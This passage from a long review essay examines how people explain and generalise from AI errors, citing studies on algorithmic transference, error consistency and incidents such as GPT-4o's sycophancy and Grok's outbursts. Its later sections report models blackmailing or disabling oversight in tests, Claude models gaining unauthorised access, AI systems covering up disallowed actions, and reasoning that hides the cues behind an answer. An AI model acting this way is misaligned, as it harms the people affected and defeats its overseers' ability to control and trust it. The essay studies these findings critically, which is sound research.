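- What would have to change to prevent it, and who could make that change?

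Whether people place the cause inside or outside the system still matters for blame, and they don't answer questions about this at random. Carro and Lagnado's participants changed their ratings depending on who had chosen to hack the bank.

For some of the listed questions, researchers can also check people's answers against the facts. Walker and colleagues describe an experiment in which one group estimated how many people could toss a coin into a shot glass or a paddling pool from five feet away. The estimates predicted how a second group would judge a player's skill, but nobody knew the true success rates. With software, a researcher can measure such rates by giving the same faint scan to each of twenty summarisers a hundred times and counting how often the "not" disappears.

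## How far people generalise from one AI error

Researchers can test how people explain an AI system's error by asking when they expect it to fail again. Someone who blames a lasting trait of the system should expect it to fail in many other cases, while someone who blames the circumstances should expect failures only where those circumstances return.

People can generalise from an error to the same task, to other tasks or to other systems. The table shows what five explanations of the missing "not" predict in each case.

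| Explanation | Same contract again | Other documents | Other summarisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The summariser is careless | Likely to fail | Likely to fail on many kinds | Likely to fail only if they are similar |
| The summariser is bad with negatives | Likely to fail | Likely to fail on negatives | Likely to fail only if they are similar |
| The clause is confusing | Likely to fail | Likely to fail on similar clauses | Likely to fail on this clause |
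| The scan is faint | Likely to fail with this scan | Likely to fail on faint scans | Likely to fail with this scan |
| An unlucky random choice of words | Unlikely to fail | Unlikely to fail | Unlikely to fail |

Asking people whether the same failure will recur on the same task reveals little about how they explain it, because they would expect it to recur under any explanation except bad luck. Belanche and colleagues' question about bad service at the hotel has this weakness. Asking about other tasks is more informative because it shows whether people have inferred a broad fault or a narrow one.

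Predictions about other systems are harder to interpret, because a user may expect rival summarisers to misread the clause either because she blames the clause or because she blames the summariser and thinks summarisers are much alike. Asking for the same predictions about humans helps, since a confusing clause should also mislead human readers. If people expect other machines to repeat a machine's error more than they expect other humans to repeat a human's, they probably think the cause is something that machines share.

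### From one system to another

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 people. Its main finding, called "algorithmic transference", is that people generalise more from one algorithm to another than from one person to another. All the studies used written scenarios, mostly about government benefits, and measured opinions rather than behaviour.

One scenario came from a news story about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy. Participants read that the state cut her home care from 56 hours a week to 32 after either an algorithm or a person recalculated it. They then rated how likely an algorithm or a person working for Kentucky was to make wrong calculations too, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The gap was about the same in a nationally representative sample that read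 about a different benefit (4.81 against 4.30), and among people with a background in computing or high technology who read about false accusations of fraud (5.30 against 4.78).

The 502 people in Study 2 read that either an algorithm or a person in Michigan had got most unemployment benefit calculations wrong. They rated the chance of wrong calculations in Arkansas at 5.44 for an algorithm and 4.77 for a person. Everyone had first read that 35 to 40% of such calculations are inaccurate on average, which should have reduced any difference in what they expected of algorithms and people. Participants who scored well on a 16-question quiz about AI and algorithms generalised about as much as those who scored badly.

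The main weakness of these studies is that every participant read about a failure. Without a group that didn't, it is hard to know how much of the gap comes from reading about the failure and how much was there beforehand. Some people may already expect an algorithm to be worse at working out benefits. The gap was also only about half a point to one point, and participants thought the second person was fairly likely to fail too.

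### Why people expect other algorithms to fail

Longoni and colleagues argue that people expect other algorithms to fail because they think algorithms are all much the same. In Study 2, participants rated how similar the algorithms, or people, doing such work across the country were to each other. The average rating was 5.60 out of 7 for algorithms and 4.46 for people. This difference in perceived similarity statistically accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap in expected failure between algorithms and people.

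The study also measured locus, or how internal the cause of a decision seemed. Participants saw the algorithm's decision as more internally caused than the person's (4.17 versus 5.10, where lower numbers meant more internal causes). But this difference explained none of the gap in expected failure, which seems to count against the view that people generalise because they see errors as traits.

However, the locus questions were about why the algorithm or person had carried out the task, not why it had gone wrong. For example, participants chose whether the motivation was intrinsic or extrinsic, and whether the task was done for its own sake or for an external reason. A clerk who calculates benefits because she is paid to has an external reason for doing the task, but may get the sums wrong because she is bad at arithmetic. We therefore can't tell from the study whether people's explanations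 of the error affected how far they generalised from it.

Perceived similarity is also compatible with a trait explanation, because it matters most to people who already think something about the algorithm was at fault. If participants thought the Michigan algorithm had failed because an official typed in the wrong figures, its resemblance to the Arkansas algorithm would be no reason to expect another failure. But participants rated similarity after predicting what would happen in Arkansas, so some may have called the algorithms similar to justify their prediction.

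Study 3 is stronger evidence because it varied similarity directly. Some of its 403 participants read that states' algorithms have very little in common because different contractors train them. This reduced the expected failure of the second algorithm from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 that participants gave a person after a similar message. Longoni and colleagues point out that if people just disliked algorithms, or held them to higher standards, they should still have rated the algorithm worse than the person after reading this.

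The result also partly compensates for the missing comparison group. People who believe that two algorithms have nothing in common have little reason to generalise from one to the other, and these participants thought the algorithm and the person were about equally likely to fail. But the message was close to an instruction not to generalise. A user who only notices that two summarisers come from different companies may still generalise from one to the other.

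Another study tested human oversight. Its 304 participants read about a failure in Michigan and then rated the chance of wrong calculations in Ohio. The ratings were 5.39 for an algorithm working alone, 4.60 for a person, and 4.30 for an algorithm that made an initial calculation for a person to finalise. Longoni and colleagues conclude that oversight eliminates algorithmic transference.

That conclusion is too strong, because only the Ohio algorithm ever had a human overseer, while the Michigan algorithm, which had failed, worked alone in both versions. Participants may have thought that Ohio's algorithm was just as bad as Michigan's but that the overseer would catch its mistakes. To learn whether oversight changes what people infer from an error, researchers would need to describe an overseen system that failed. If people blame the overseer for such a failure, as some of the studies of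 shared work suggest, they might generalise much less about the algorithm.

In a study of 400 people, the tendency to generalise more from an algorithm's error than from a person's was reliable only among those who scored above 3.17 out of 5 for discomfort with new technology, slightly below the average of 3.41. After reading about an algorithm's error, participants rated the chance that another algorithm would fail at 5.14, higher than the equivalent ratings for people (4.46) and brands (4.21).

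In three further studies, participants read about a failure by either an algorithm or a person, then considered applying for benefits or consumer protection from a state that used the same kind of decision-maker. Those in the algorithm group were less willing to apply. Expectations of failure accounted for only about a quarter to a third of this difference, so most of it had some other source, such as a dislike of having an algorithm decide on one's benefits.

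In *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found, across four experiments in different settings, that people generalised more widely from AI errors than from comparable human errors. They suggest a different reason, which is that people think AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes. In Weiner's terms, these people see the cause of an AI error as stable, which is what the trait view predicts. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had a similar belief about the forecasting model.

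But a system's inability to learn is a better reason to expect that system to repeat its error than to expect the same error from a different one. A user who thinks her summariser will never learn to handle negatives has no reason to doubt a rival that has always handled them well, unless she assumes that the rival has the same fault. Perceived inflexibility therefore probably combines with perceived similarity to make people generalise from one system to another.

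### Judging all AIs by one

In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) asked about whole groups instead of one other system. Some participants read about an AI or human office assistant that deliberately installed malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind with its work. The damage disrupted its colleagues' work and got many of them into trouble. Other participants read that the assistant had installed ordinary software in the usual way, which gave these experiments a baseline that Longoni and colleagues' studies lacked.

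Participants then rated how likely the assistant and its group were to behave immorally, for example by doing something illegal after an authority told them not to. The table shows the average ratings of the groups, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much).

| Group | After ordinary behaviour | After wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants (Study 1) | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human assistants (Study 1) | 2.67 | 3.49 |
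| AIs in general (Study 2) | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general (Study 2) | 4.05 | 4.15 |

In Study 1 (720 participants), one assistant's wrongdoing damaged the reputation of both chatbot and human assistants. The effect was somewhat larger for chatbots, but the difference could have been due to chance. In Study 2 (684 participants), the assistant was called Ezal and participants rated AIs and humans in general. Ezal's wrongdoing made people think worse of AIs when Ezal was an AI, but hardly affected their opinion of humans when Ezal was a human.

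Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, and suggest that people see AIs as more similar to one another than humans are. But people have a good reason to treat the two groups differently, because they have much less experience of AIs. Adults have met thousands of people and know about crimes far worse than Ezal's, so they learn almost nothing new about humanity from one dishonest human assistant. Participants who read about Ezal the AI still expected less wrongdoing from AIs (3.61) than those who read about Ezal the human expected from humans (4.15).

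Study 1 is the fairer comparison, because chatbot assistants and human assistants are both fairly narrow groups, and it found no reliable difference. Manoli and colleagues acknowledge that this is in tension with algorithmic transference. This may be because their assistant did wrong on purpose, while the benefits algorithms made mistakes. A person can think that any assistant, human or AI, might be tempted to avoid work, but that only algorithms all miscalculate in the same way. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how suspicion of bad intentions spreads than of how people generalise from errors like a dropped "not".

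### From one task to another

If people think AI has a single general level of ability, a failure at one task should lower their expectations for all others. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues found signs of this in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023). They had 203 people answer sixteen sets of twelve trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and the score of another player, either a person or an AI system. The AI scores came from real language models chosen to match the human players' accuracy on each topic.

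Participants who never learned the actual scores thought, on average, that the AI would beat them by 3.0 points out of 12 and that another person would beat them by 0.8. People also expected the AI's performance to vary less between topics than a person's. They treated its abilities as highly correlated even after seeing evidence that they weren't. Someone who thinks this way would probably take a bad result in art history as a sign that the AI is also weaker at mathematics.

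However, Kelly and colleagues measured people's estimates of an AI's scores, not their reactions to a particular error. The high correlation may also partly reflect optimism, because expecting an AI to do well at everything leaves less room for its estimated scores to vary. That optimism could lead people to dismiss one bad answer as a fluke, if they are confident enough in the AI's general ability.

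People seem to generalise much more narrowly from a single answer. In a survey for *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked participants to estimate the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. Participants then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, ranging from law and medicine to logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate.

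The researchers therefore concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to change people's minds and collected nearly 19,000 responses. They used these to train BERT, a small language model, to predict when people would revise an estimate. For example, BERT predicted that a wrong answer in chemistry would affect expectations about a question on metabolism, but a right answer about a television sitcom would not affect expectations about arithmetic. The average predicted probability of a revision was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. Both figures are probably too high for ordinary pairs of questions, because BERT was trained mainly on pairs the researchers had selected. The difference still suggests that people learn more from an AI's errors than from its successes.

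These results don't necessarily contradict Kelly and colleagues' findings. Their participants judged scores on sets of twelve questions, while Vafa and colleagues' participants saw only one answer. People may think that an AI's abilities are linked but that one wrong answer is too little evidence to conclude much about any of them.

Narrow generalisation doesn't show that people blame the question rather than the AI. Someone who decides that an AI is bad at chemistry has still attributed the error to a trait, even though that trait predicts failure only in chemistry and related subjects. The survey is evidence against the idea that people treat one error as proof that an AI is generally incompetent.

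It also does not show whether people generalise more narrowly about AI than about humans. In a small follow-up, Vafa and colleagues found that people's predictions were more accurate for other humans than for language models. But participants did not know whether each answer came from a human or an AI, so they could not have applied different rules to the two.

### Errors on tasks that people find easy

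How far people generalise also depends on which task the AI fails. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) propose in *Human Learning about AI* that people judge an AI's failures by how hard the task would be for a human. In their model, an agent's chance of success rises with its ability and falls with the task's difficulty, so failing an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one.

Suppose again that half of all summarisers are good and half are poor. Good ones fail on 2% of easy clauses and 40% of hard ones, while poor ones fail on 20% of easy clauses and 60% of hard ones. After one failure on a hard clause, a user should raise her estimate of the chance that the summariser is poor from 50% to 60%. After one failure on an easy clause instead, she should raise it from 50% to 91%. This reasoning is sound as long as the clauses she finds easy are also easy for summarisers.

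Dreyfuss and Raux gave an early version of ChatGPT 414 problems from an international school mathematics test. It answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for humans, but it was no more likely to succeed on problems that humans found easy than on those they found hard. Participants, who earned money for accurate predictions, still expected it to do better on the easy problems, though they relied on human difficulty about half as much when judging ChatGPT as when judging a person. They also lowered their expectations more after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

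A field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice, found that such judgements can affect behaviour. About 900 current or expecting parents saw real conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood a question. Other parents had rated all the answers as equally useless, but some misunderstandings were much more reasonable than others. For example, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one is a more understandable mistake than advice on baby food.

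Participants' expectations of Dewey fell 80% more after unreasonable mistakes than after reasonable ones. They could then choose a link to Dewey or to parenting articles. Dewey was chosen by 39% of those who had seen unreasonable mistakes and 49% of those who had seen reasonable ones, but only 1.3% and 3.3% of the two groups, respectively, then used it. The difference in use is statistically significant, but the choice of link is better evidence because only about 6 people in the first group and 15 in the second used Dewey.

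Dreyfuss and Raux measure a problem's difficulty by the share of humans who get it wrong, and a mistake's reasonableness by the share of reasonable people who would misunderstand in the same way. Both are versions of what Kelley called consensus, and observers generalise less from an error when consensus is high. This supports the view that people judge AI much as they judge each other, and means they take the situation into account. But they judge how hard the situation was for a machine by how well humans perform, which can be a poor guide.

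People may generalise more from an AI's performance when it seems human. In one experiment, 117 people repeatedly chose whether a human or an AI should attempt a mathematics problem, and saw whether their choice succeeded. The AI was better than humans at problems they found hard, but worse at those they found easy. After 60 rounds, 34% of the people whose AI had a name and appeared to type its answers chose it for both kinds of problem, compared with 15% of those whose AI was presented as an impersonal "black box". People who saw the human-like version were more likely to assume that an AI that was good at hard problems must also be good at easy ones.

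People also seem to start from what humans would choose when they predict an AI's choices. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked people to predict what the language model GPT-4o would choose for a user in economic problems, such as ones involving risk. The average predictions were closer to human choices than to the model's. The problems were matters of preference with no correct answer, so the result is only indirect evidence about errors.

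An experiment at Microsoft Research found much less evidence that errors on easy tasks reduce reliance more than errors on hard ones. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues showed 577 American adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid real money to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents each time it succeeded.

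The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five, so people expected past failures to continue. But it was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Because the bids were real, this result deserves more weight than most questionnaire answers, but it does not prove that difficulty makes no difference. Two extra errors reduced bids by only two or three cents, and the experiment was not precise enough to rule out an effect of difficulty of that size.

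Participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less for the tool after seeing five errors if the errors were on easy diagrams. Errors on easy diagrams also lowered participants' opinions of AI in general more than other errors did, as measured by statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity". People may therefore think less of AI after it fails at something easy without becoming much less willing to pay for the tool that made the mistake.

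The experiments also gave people different amounts of evidence. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants saw one result before revising their predictions about a mathematics problem, so its difficulty was one of the few clues they had. Anthis and colleagues' participants saw ten attempts and a summary of how many had failed, so they knew the tool's error rate and had less need to guess its ability from the kind of error it made.

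People could also have generalised from an error only to similar diagrams, which average bids might not show. Someone who noticed that the tool failed only on simple diagrams might have bid less for simple diagrams and more for complex ones, leaving the average about the same. To find out, researchers would need to compare each person's bids on diagrams like those the tool got wrong with their bids on diagrams like those it got right.

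## Whether AI errors really are stable properties of the system

Expecting an AI system to repeat an error is a bias only if the system is unlikely to repeat it. In most experiments on how people explain AI errors, the researchers invented the failure, so there is no true cause to compare participants' answers with. Researchers can identify a true cause by running real software repeatedly.

### Dividing errors into four parts

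Suppose a researcher runs three summarisers on three contract clauses, a hundred times each, and counts how often the "not" disappears. The error rates might look like this:

| | Plain clause | Tangled clause | Faint scan | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser A | 10% | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Summariser B | 10% | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Summariser C | 10% | 100% | 40% | 50% |
| Average | 10% | 40% | 40% | 30% |

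If each run scores 1 for an error and 0 for a correct summary, the overall error rate of 0.3 gives the scores a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. That variance has four sources:

- System: A and B are 10 points below the overall average and C is 20 points above it, which contributes (0.1² + 0.1² + 0.2²) / 3 = 0.02.
- Input: the plain clause is 20 points below the average and the other two are 10 points above it, which also contributes 0.02.
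- Interaction: the nine error rates have a variance of 0.08, and system and input explain only half of it. The other 0.04 comes from particular pairings, above all C with the tangled clause.
- Random sampling: runs of the same summariser on the same clause still differ. An error rate of *p* contributes *p*(1 − *p*), and the average over the nine cells is 0.13.

Random sampling therefore accounts for about 62% of the variance, interaction for 19%, and system and input for just under 10% each.

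System, input and random sampling correspond to Kelley's person, stimulus and circumstances, but the interaction between system and input does not fit any one of these categories. Only C has special trouble with the tangled clause. A user who saw it fail there would be right to expect the same failure tomorrow, but calling C careless would be a mistake, because it handles the other two clauses as well as A and B do.

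The shares depend on what the researcher chooses to test. Three products built on one language model would differ less than three unrelated ones, so the system would seem to matter less. Errors that are individually random can also occur at a stable rate. Nobody can predict which of A's summaries of a plain clause will be wrong, but about 10% will be, and that rate is as much a property of A as trouble with tangled clauses is of C.

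### How often the same error comes back

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured the random part of language models' errors. They tested models including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, giving each model the same tasks at least 30 times. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, and fixing bugs in real software. They divided each model's error into a consistent part, which statisticians call bias, and an inconsistent part, which they call variance.

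The division is easiest to follow for the software tasks, where the model's code either passes or fails each of a series of tests. If the code fails a test in a fraction *e* of attempts, then

error = *e* = *e*² + *e*(1 − *e*)

where *e*² is the consistent part and *e*(1 − *e*) the variance. Code that fails a test in 27 of 30 attempts has an error of 0.9, of which only 0.09, or a tenth, is variance. For code that fails in 3 of 30 attempts the error is 0.1, and nine-tenths of it is variance. Hägele and colleagues call this share "error-incoherence".

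The share of error that came from inconsistency rose with the length of the model's reasoning and the number of actions it took. Models reason for longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer-than-usual reasoning were more inconsistent but about equally accurate. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and more inconsistent on the hardest, though the second trend was less clear.

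Harder tasks thus seem to produce more random errors. A single failure at the end of a long job is weak evidence of a trait, because the next attempt may well fail differently or succeed. In another test with o4-mini, averaging the answers from several attempts reduced the variance in proportion to the number of attempts, but didn't change the consistent part of the error. A user who has the system redo her contract can therefore get rid of a random error, but not a consistent one like C's.

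The paper drew sharp criticism, mostly for its conclusions about the dangers of future AI. RobertM's *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that the random share of a model's error doesn't measure how much error there is. A nearly perfect model whose few remaining errors were random would count as extremely incoherent, and could still pursue a harmful goal very effectively. RobertM also argues that in most of the experiments coherence stayed the same or improved with model size. One of the researchers replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they measured. Whether errors are consistent across samples is a much narrower question than whether an AI has coherent goals, but it is the one a user needs answered when she wonders whether an error will come back.

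*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* disputes the finding that models are more inconsistent when they reason for longer. On many questions, a long chain of plausible reasoning could lead to more of the possible answers than a short one. The extra inconsistency would then come from the question rather than the model.

The experiments have two further limits for the four-part split. In the multiple-choice tests, Hägele and colleagues varied the worked examples before each question, using ten sets with three runs each, so the variance they measured includes the effect of context as well as chance. They also analysed each model separately, so the consistent part combines system, input and interaction. If a model always misses a question, the model may be weak or the question may be too hard for every model. In addition, all the models date from 2025, so the exact figures may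 not hold for newer ones.

### Wording and context

In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) note that small changes to a request can produce "wildly different responses" from an AI system, though they add that the wording of an opinion poll also drastically affects people's answers.

Context can also affect a model's answer without appearing in its written reasoning. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which experimenters gave models a hint about the answer to a test question, for example by hiding it in the question's metadata. Models often switched to the hinted answer, but their written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 20–30% of cases. So a user who asks a system why it made a mistake may get an explanation that leaves out the real cause.

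Users can easily overestimate the effect of wording too. Suppose the summariser drops the "not" from a plain clause in 10% of runs. A user sees this happen, rewords her request and tries again. She has a 90% chance of getting a correct summary even if the new wording makes no difference, and she will probably conclude that her first request was badly worded. To find out whether the wording mattered, she would have to run both versions many times.

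### Different models, same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that different models often make the same error. This counts against another claim by Schneier and Sanders, that language models' errors are scattered almost evenly across topics, with a model as likely to get calculus wrong as to claim that cabbages eat goats. If errors were that random, two models would seldom make the same one.

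One study analysed answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one covering 71 models and the other 349. For each pair of models, it measured how often both chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. The average was 60% on the first leaderboard, where random choices would have given 33%, and 42% on the second, where they would have given about 13%.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer have no publicly known connection, but they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed.

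These figures show that models tend to fail in the same way, but not how often they fail on the same cases. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes a study by Toups, Bommasani and colleagues that examined this in nine commercial systems for text, images and speech. The systems for a given task all failed or all succeeded on the same case more often than the researchers' baseline predicted. When one system improved, it mainly helped people whom the others already classified correctly. The data came from 2020 to 2022, before chatbots were widespread, but the leaderboard findings give little reason to think that models have since become more varied.

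Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market. Twenty firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably a poor fit, so the models may have been right to agree about them.

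People who expect other AI systems to fail because one did, as in the studies of algorithmic transference, are therefore partly justified. If one summariser misreads a clause, another is more likely to misread it too, probably in the same way. But this is evidence about errors on the same input, and it doesn't show that one model's mistake in a contract makes a different model more likely to get a tax return wrong, which is closer to what participants in those studies were predicting.

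Shared weaknesses also complicate Kelley's consensus test. If three rival tools drop the same "not", the clause may be confusing, or the tools may have learned from much the same text. In the four-part split, a weakness common to all the summarisers would count as a property of the input, because every system in the table would fail on that input. The researcher would discover the mistake only by adding human readers as a fourth row. The Stanford article includes such a comparison, using 656 skin images. Three models tended to fail or succeed together more than expected on darker skin and slightly less than expected on lighter skin. Dermatologists showed no such difference, so the cause can't simply have been that some images were harder for everyone.

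### What lay in the model and what in its instructions

Two widely reported failures in 2025 show that the cause of an AI error can be hard to find even when the developer investigates. On 24 April, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy of a GPT‑4o update to its training. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's responses on several measures and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.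 OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not report testing the effect of each change separately. Its shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, similarly attributes the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback.

In this case, the tendency to flatter was a real disposition of the model, and it appeared across conversations with many users. Yet on the Sunday night, OpenAI reduced much of the harm by editing the system prompt. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Editing the prompt can therefore suppress a fault that came from training, so fixing a fault this way is poor evidence that the prompt caused it. The fault was stable only until OpenAI replaced the model, less than a week after the release began. Users who concluded in April that ChatGPT flattered people were right, but they would have needed new evidence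 to conclude the same in May.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, mostly blamed instructions for the failures of its chatbot Grok. In May 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa unprompted. xAI's explanation, which appears in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025), was that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. If that is accurate, the situation explains most of what happened, much as the exam question did in Jones and Harris's essay experiment.

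The case of July 2025, when Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", is less clear. According to xAI's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update had reintroduced old instructions for 16 hours. xAI removed parts of the instructions one at a time to see which mattered, and identified three lines that told Grok not to be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. Wccftech's *Grok meltdown* quotes the company's conclusion that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

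The test does not establish that conclusion. If the behaviour stops when a line is removed, the line was necessary for it, but the model may have been necessary too. Telling a chatbot to be blunt and to match the tone of a conversation is not the same as telling it to praise Hitler, and another model might have followed the same lines harmlessly. In the four-part split, this would be an interaction between system and input. xAI could have tested for one by giving the three lines to other companies' models. It also had an obvious interest in clearing its main product of blame. The lines it named were not the only recent change, since PolitiFact reports that xAI had told Grok over the preceding holiday weekend to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect".

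A third problem arose with Grok 4, a new version of the model. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation on his blog. Grok had no surname, so when a user asked for one, it searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When a user asked for its opinion, it searched for what Musk or xAI had said. The system prompt did not instruct it to do this. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports that the prompt instructed Grok to find sources representing all parties on contentious topics. This behavior must therefore have come largely from the model, though the surname problem also depended on the many online stories about the earlier failure. xAI again changed the prompt, adding that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis".

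Prompts can also fail to override what a model has learned. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes tests in which xAI's updates, mostly edits to the prompt, had moved Grok's answers to the political right on more than half the questions by 11 July, but Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion.

### Alarming behaviour in tests

Researchers disagree similarly about experiments in which AI systems blackmail or deceive people. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues put models from several companies in fictional workplaces. According to their summary, reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models from every major provider they tested showed some willingness to do harm, including blackmail and corporate espionage, when the models had enough autonomy and faced obstacles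 to their goals. Lynch and colleagues attribute this to "deliberate strategic reasoning" and rule out confusion or error. They knew of no such cases in real use at the time.

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, think much of the research on whether AI models "scheme", or covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend, is too weak to answer that question. They distinguish a model's capability, what it can do, from its propensity, what it tends to do. A model that deceives people when told to is capable of deception, but may have no propensity to deceive without being told to.

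Some of the reviewed experiments push the model hard towards the bad behaviour. In one, researchers instructed a model to achieve its goal at all costs and told it that "Nothing else matters". The model then read that it could achieve the goal by disabling an oversight mechanism. In another, a model managing investments received a message about the company's poor results along with an illegal tip. An observer who concludes from such tests that a model is ruthless may be doing what Jones and Harris's readers did when they inferred writers' views from essays whose positions had been assigned.

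The paper's title refers to research in the 1960s and 1970s on whether apes could learn language. The trainers of a chimpanzee called Washoe were impressed when she signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Summerfield and colleagues conclude that researchers studying scheming should rely less on striking anecdotes, add control conditions and consider more ordinary explanations. They don't dismiss the danger, noting that models learn from text full of human deception and that training with badly specified goals is known to produce unwanted behaviour.

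Lynch and colleagues' finding that every provider's models misbehaved is weaker evidence of a propensity to misbehave than it may seem. In Kelley's model, high consensus, meaning that different actors respond to a situation in the same way, suggests that the situation caused the behavior. But because models share so many weaknesses, the consensus could also reflect a tendency they all acquired in training. Repeating each scenario many times with one element removed, such as the threat to the model's goal, would show how much that element contributes to the misbehavior.

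Even if the blackmail depends on the scenario, a system that resorts to it whenever certain conditions hold has a recurring failure, and the practical question is how often those conditions arise outside the laboratory. Real incidents have also happened since 2025. Anthropic has published an assessment of four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, which sets out the plans of an Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, Lindsey (2026) mentions attempts by AI systems to cover up disallowed actions. He writes that investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" or on "what contextual factors drove its decisions". Real incidents therefore leave open whether the errors come from the system's character or its situation.

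### How far a model's character extends

Developers try to give their models lasting traits such as honesty. But according to Lindsey, alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model trained this way could be honest in situations like those it was trained on and much less honest elsewhere.

In an earlier experiment at Anthropic, training that reduced misbehaviour on a test of agentic misalignment did not reduce it on separate automated audits. The researchers called such training risky because it made the problem harder to detect without doing much to solve it. Someone who saw only the test results would have thought the model's character was better than it was.

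Other training had broader effects. Training Claude on documents about the principles Anthropic wants it to follow, and on stories about AIs behaving admirably, improved its behaviour in situations very unlike the training material. So did teaching it to explain why some actions are better than others. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical training on how to behave could adopt different values if they had first been trained on documents describing different principles. Two systems that give the same answers in familiar cases may therefore differ in unfamiliar ones, and a user who has seen only the familiar cases cannot tell them apart.

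## How the chosen explanation changes trust and reliance

Suppose a new user of the contract summariser thinks there is a 90% chance that it is sound and makes errors in 2% of its summaries, and a 10% chance that it is flawed and makes errors in 20%. Before seeing it fail, she should expect errors in 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8% of summaries. If it then leaves out a "not", how much she should trust it afterwards depends on why she thinks it failed.

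### What one error should do to trust

If she blames the system, she can use Bayes' rule to work out how much to change her mind. The chance of having a flawed system and seeing it make an error was 0.1 × 20% = 2%. The chance of having a sound system and seeing it make an error was 0.9 × 2% = 1.8%. One of these has happened, so the chance that her system is flawed is now 2 / 3.8, or about 53%. She should now expect errors in about 11.5% of future summaries, up from 3.8% before the error.

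Suppose she instead blames a blurred scan, and thinks the blur was as likely to cause the error in a sound system as in a flawed one. She then learns nothing from the error about which system she has. She should still expect errors in 3.8% of summaries of clear scans, and more only when a scan is blurred. If she thinks the two explanations are equally likely, her estimate for clear scans should be in between, at about 7.6%.

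These estimates affect her reliance, or how much she follows the system's output in practice. If she rereads any contract where she thinks the chance of an error is above 5%, blaming the system will lead her to reread them all, while blaming the scan will lead her to reread only the blurred ones.

Either explanation can leave her trusting the system too little or too much, as the table shows for clear scans.

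| Her explanation | Errors she expects | If the system is sound (2% errors) | If the system is flawed (20% errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system is at fault | 11.5% | She trusts it far too little | She still trusts it too much |
| The scan is at fault | 3.8% | She trusts it slightly too little | She trusts it far too much |

Blaming the scan can also make her trust the system too little on blurred scans. If the error was a fluke and the summariser handles blur well, she will reread those contracts unnecessarily.

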